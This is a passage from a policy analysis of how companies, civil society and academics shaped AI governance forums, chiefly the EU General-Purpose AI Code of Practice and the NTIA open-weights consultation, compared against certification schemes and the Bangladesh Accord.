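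The final text partly restored the role of fundamental rights. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists, in its safety chapter, four risks that every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of them. Developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they decide for themselves whether they have found any. The rights groups may have won this change, though it also follows the Act's definition of systemic risk, which mentions fundamental rights.

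The copyright provisions also weakened between drafts. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required developers that acquired datasets from other companies to check the copyright status of the contents. The third draft required only reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information, and the final version dropped the measure. Google and Microsoft had objected that the earlier drafts reversed the burden of proof. Authors and publishers had pressed for stronger rules throughout. Their trade bodies have far more money than most rights groups, so a lack of resources does not fully explain why they lost.

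The requirement for outside assessment, by contrast, became stricter. The first draft included assessments by independent experts. Interface, a think tank, wanted them by default, with an exemption only if a developer searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. One nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that technology companies had resisted external evaluation, though less fiercely than they had resisted the copyright rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the third draft had considerably diluted the Code's safeguards but welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to avoid an outside assessment.

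Under the final Code, signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test their models unless a model is as safe as one that has already passed, or they cannot find evaluators after a reasonable effort. The Code's example of such an effort is a public call open for 20 working days. Evaluators must receive adequate access, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that this can include a model's internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards.

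The clause survived even though companies resisted it, which is the best evidence that people outside the companies changed the Code. But the academics with the most influence were probably the chairs, because drafting the text gives a professor much more power than commenting on it. Several chairs worked on AI safety or model evaluation and might have included the clause even if no think tank had written to them.

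Open-source developers also made gains. The second draft would have required every signatory to forbid copyright-infringing uses in its terms, which an open-source licence cannot do because it has to allow any use. The third draft made an exception for models with such licences, according to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*. In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face also welcomed changes to the way developers assess models derived from others. Hugging Face had taken part in the companies' workshops, so these gains are little evidence of what open-source nonprofits could achieve from the plenary. The Code's exemption from some documentation duties came from the AI Act, so no participant in the drafting can take credit for it.

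The chairs thanked participants for feedback that had led to "substantial changes" in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but did not say who had asked for each change. Their statement on the final safety chapter likewise groups providers, civil society and independent experts together and mentions "difficult trade-offs". A table of requests, decisions and reasons would have let anyone check whose requests were adopted.

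### Signatures and enforcement

*Regulating AI Agents* reports that 24 developers had signed the Code by March 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mistral and IBM, which publish weights, had also signed. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the AI Act. The disagreement therefore did not follow the divide between open-source advocates and large laboratories.

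Companies had bargaining power because the drafters needed their signatures. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if the developers stayed away. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the drafting. Other groups stayed because they feared that the minimum standards would fall further without them, although they also worried about lending their names to a weak text. The final Code does not show whether leaving or staying was the better decision.

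The companies' legal duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them for new models a year later and will gain it for older models in August 2027, as the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains. The Commission can demand information, test a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show whether the Code has changed how companies test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some outside evaluators before they signed, so their use of them now would prove little. Better evidence would be a company that gave evaluators deeper access than before, or delayed a release because of what they found.

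One dispute shows how hard it can be to correct the Code afterwards. A member of the European Parliament complained that the AI Act requires developers to keep information on the energy they use, while the Code appears to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could judge only whether the Code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* (2026). The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026). If the Commission is right, a group that loses the argument over one clause can only ask it to reject the whole Code.

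### Two projects on AI-generated media

The Partnership on AI, which Access Now left in 2020, is an example of a forum with no legal backing. Leibowicz studied two of its projects on synthetic media, meaning images, video and sound that AI has generated or significantly altered. In the first, the Partnership helped govern Facebook's competition to find software that could detect deepfakes. The second produced a voluntary framework on consent, disclosure and harmful uses. Eighteen organisations took part in at least one of the projects, including the BBC, Google, OpenAI and the human-rights group Witness.

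Leibowicz interviewed 23 people for about an hour each. Thirteen came from organisations that had taken part: seven from industry, three from civil society and three from the media. The other ten were policymakers in North America and Europe who had not taken part. She included them partly because they might be more critical.

Participants described learning from one another. One from the media concluded from the competition that it would be "unethical to deploy deepfake detectors", because people who make fakes can adapt to get past them. Many came to think that a label should explain how an image was made or edited, since a label that only mentions AI does not tell viewers whether the image is misleading. The study reported these changes in belief but did not measure whether companies then labelled images differently or whether viewers understood the images better.

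The interviewees disagreed about how much voluntary guidance can do. Some valued the Partnership's independence from any single company and its ability to work out norms before legislators addressed the subject. But an industry participant who had worked on voluntary commitments said they were "not effective at motivating action of any kind". Many thought guidance could inform regulation but not replace it.

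Timing also mattered. Participants felt they had more time to prepare between 2017 and 2022. After ChatGPT appeared, governments and the press wanted answers faster, and one civil society participant found companies less willing to write rules with outsiders.

Leibowicz discloses that she led both projects and knew many of the interviewees. Several people declined to be interviewed because of constraints from their employers, and those who had joined the projects probably already believed in this kind of work. Her evidence supports the claim that a mixed forum can change what its members know, but it gives much weaker support for the claim that companies acted on that knowledge.

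### The American consultation on open weights

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public whether the government should restrict the publication of powerful models' weights. President Biden's executive order on AI had required the inquiry. Laboratories, open-source companies, academics, nonprofits and individuals submitted more than 300 comments.

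In July 2024, the NTIA's report recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and be ready to act if the risks grew. This was close to the best result open-source advocates could have hoped for. The report also relied on the concept of marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues had set out in February. Some of those researchers had submitted comments to the NTIA.

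Even so, the comments may not have caused the result. The NTIA had already asked in its original questions how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed models, which is most of what marginal risk means. Alan Davidson, who led the agency, had been a vice-president at Mozilla and knew the case for openness well. The lack of strong evidence of harm at the time also made a ban hard to justify, regardless of the comments. To show that the comments mattered, a researcher would need to compare the result with an internal draft written before they arrived, or with the decision of a similar agency that didn't consult anyone.

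The recommendation was also not binding. Companies could still publish or withhold weights, and the next administration could ignore it.

### Companies' influence in older forums

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules that US federal agencies issued between 1994 and 2001, and almost 1,700 public comments on them. They recorded whether each comment asked for more or less regulation than the agency had proposed, then checked whether the final rule moved in that direction. Only comments from business were associated with changes in the final rules. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

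Most of these rules concerned technical subjects and drew few comments. A public fight over open weights might go differently, because politicians and journalists would be watching. Businesses may also have won because they supplied better information about what a rule would cost, or because they wrote mainly when they expected the agency to agree. But the study suggests that inviting public comment on drafts, as both the Frontier Model Forum and the Open Secure AI Alliance have done, gives outsiders little influence by itself.

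Talks can fail without a vote, as happened after the NTIA brought companies and privacy groups together in 2014 to write a code of conduct for facial recognition. After 16 months the privacy groups asked for agreement on what they saw as the simplest case, that a company should get consent before identifying a stranger on the street by name. The companies would not agree. In June 2015 nine groups left, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Consumer Federation of America. A year later the remaining participants published voluntary guidance that included no general duty to obtain consent.

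Illinois offers a rough comparison. Since 2008, its law has required companies to get written consent before collecting people's face scans, and it lets individuals sue. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its photo-tagging feature. In November 2021, it announced that it would close the feature and delete more than a billion people's face templates, citing social concerns and regulatory uncertainty. The settlement was probably not the only cause, but the law made the groups' demand enforceable, which the talks had never done.

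Giving civil society groups a vote does not guarantee a different result. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes technical standards for the web, spent several years developing a standard for playing copy-protected video in browsers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a member, feared that companies would use copyright law against researchers who looked for security flaws in the copy protection. It asked the other members to promise not to sue these researchers, but they did not adopt the promise. In September 2017, after the EFF appealed, the members approved the standard by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions, and the EFF resigned the same day.

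Every member had one vote in that ballot, but companies made up much of the membership. The main browsers already supported copy protection, so rejecting the standard would not have removed it. The EFF might have obtained more if it had won the promise it sought before the browser makers shipped copy protection.

The human-rights organisation MSI Integrity spent a decade studying 40 international initiatives in which companies and civil society set standards together, in industries such as farming, mining and clothing. In *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), it concluded that these initiatives had not protected people from abuses by companies or helped victims obtain a remedy, though they could be useful for dialogue and learning. Few gave a seat on their governing body to the workers and communities their standards were supposed to protect.

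MSI Integrity had hoped to improve such initiatives and did not set out to reach this conclusion. It mainly assessed how the initiatives were designed and run, and could not compare each one with a similar industry that had no initiative. Some may therefore have done more good than it detected.

### Studies that found benefits

The Forest Stewardship Council certifies timber from forests that meet its environmental and social standards. Economic, environmental and social groups each hold a third of the votes in its general assembly, so timber companies cannot outvote everyone else. In *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) matched villages near certified logging concessions on Borneo with similar villages near uncertified ones, and compared how the two groups changed between 2000 and 2008.

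Certification reduced deforestation by five percentage points, air pollution by 31% and respiratory infections by 32%, but the remaining forest had more gaps. Matching cannot remove every difference between companies, and a manager who volunteers for certification may already have planned to treat the forest and its neighbours better.

Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, used similar methods to study the same label in Mexico and could not detect any effect on forest loss. Both places had a balanced vote over the standard, so the vote cannot explain the difference in results.

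The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil also produced a positive result, though its board is less balanced, with growers, processors, manufacturers, retailers and banks outnumbering nonprofits. *Effect of Oil Palm Sustainability Certification on Deforestation and Fire in Indonesia* (Carlson et al., 2018) found that certification cut the yearly rate of forest loss on participating plantations from an expected 9.8% to 6.6%. However, most of these plantations had little forest left when they joined. Companies had volunteered where the promise required the least change, as the signatories of several AI pledges have done.

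All three studies measure the combined effect of rules, inspections and access to better-paying customers, so they don't show how much of that effect came from giving civil society a vote. A study of factories in Bangladesh comes closer to isolating this. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many factories had ignored it. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with 29 clothing companies that decided to enforce the law on their suppliers, and randomly assigned 84 factories to early enforcement or a comparison group.

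The early group's committees became more active, and measures of safety improved slightly, with no loss of wages, jobs or productivity. The factories that went first were chosen at random, so better managers could not have opted in early. The gains came mainly in factories that were already well run. In badly run factories, safety did not improve and workers became less satisfied with their jobs. The experiment tested the combined effect of giving affected people seats and having a customer that could punish the factory for leaving those seats empty.

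After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, global clothing brands and trade unions signed the legally binding Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Brands and unions had equal seats on its steering committee, which the International Labour Organization chaired. Inspectors published their reports, brands had to stop buying from factories that refused repairs, and unions could take a brand to arbitration. One brand paid $2.3 million to settle such a case in 2018. Factories carried out most of the required repairs, but the government and other companies were also pressing for safer buildings, so the improvement can't be credited to the Accord alone.

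### Which features go with results

The cases differ in five features that the founders of a new forum could choose.

| Case | Binding rules? | Who pays? | Who decides? | Published reasons? | Who enforces? | Best evidence of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Public funds | Expert chairs; Commission approves | In general terms | Commission, since August 2026 | Text |
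| Synthetic-media framework | No | Companies and foundations | Partnership on AI, seeking consensus | Partly | Nobody | Participants' views |
| US report on open weights | No | Public funds | Government agency | Yes | Nobody | Text, cause unclear |
| US facial-recognition talks | No | Public funds | Participants, by consensus | Partly | Nobody directly | No consent rule |
| Web copy protection | No | Mostly members | One vote per member | Yes, but not individual votes | Nobody | Outsiders' request failed |
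| Forest Stewardship Council | For certified companies | Mostly fees | Three groups with equal votes | Audit summaries | Auditors | Forests and health, in some places |
| Bangladesh Accord | Yes | Clothing brands | Brands and unions equally | Inspection reports | Arbitrators and buyers | Factory repairs |

Outside enforcement has the clearest association with changes in conduct. Loggers could lose their certification, Bangladeshi factories could lose customers, and Facebook could lose in court. The forums that could not punish anyone produced documents and, at best, a better understanding of the subject. In an AI forum without a regulator, similar pressure could come only from cloud hosts or large customers that refused untested models.

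The effect of binding rules is harder to judge separately from the effect of enforcement, because bodies that enforce rules usually have binding ones. The EU's experience also suggests that companies lobby harder over a text that regulators will use, and that the drafters may weaken it to win the companies' signatures.

The evidence for balanced votes is mixed. The forest council and the Accord both have them, but the palm-oil roundtable achieved some results without them. Equal votes may still affect what a standard covers. An industry majority could have kept respiratory infections or fire exits out of the discussion, and no one studying the finished standard would see the omission.

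Independent funding is even less clearly linked to outcomes. The bodies with the best evidence of results took most of their money from companies, and public funds paid for the talks that the privacy groups abandoned. Company money seems less harmful when a contract requires companies to pay and prevents them from cutting the amount after a decision they dislike. Outsiders' own budgets may matter more than the forum's. In the EU process, organizations with one or two people could not follow four working groups as quickly as a company with a full policy department.

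Published reasons have not obviously changed conduct in any of these cases, but they would make influence easier to see and might help a group decide whether to stay. Article 19 could have pointed to a clause it had won, or Reporters Without Borders could have pointed to a list of requests that the chairs had refused without explanation.

Control over drafting is a sixth feature, and it may have mattered more than some of the others. Academics had real power over the EU Code as chairs. But university researchers do not automatically share such power with the public. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers on software that academics developed with outside participants, which found that most of the projects gave those participants no influence over the main aims.

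All of these patterns rest on only seven cases. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and several of the seven bodies in the table share the same combination. The cases are also not a random sample. The press reports walkouts, but a charity that quietly persuades a company to drop a bad idea may never mention it. Researchers also study certification more than other arrangements because satellites can measure forests. They can't directly count the cyberattacks that a laboratory prevented by testing its model properly.

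A new forum could get better evidence by testing whether academic and civil society members change its own drafts. If it had eight working groups, it could draw lots to add these members to four groups in the first year and the other four in the second. Reviewers who did not know which groups had outsiders would then rank all eight by how much their drafts changed. There are 70 ways to choose four groups out of eight, so if the outsiders made no difference, their groups would have a 1 in 70 chance of taking the top four places. The forum would have to fix each group's agenda before announcing the draw, because otherwise companies could easily move their most controversial proposals to the groups without outsiders.
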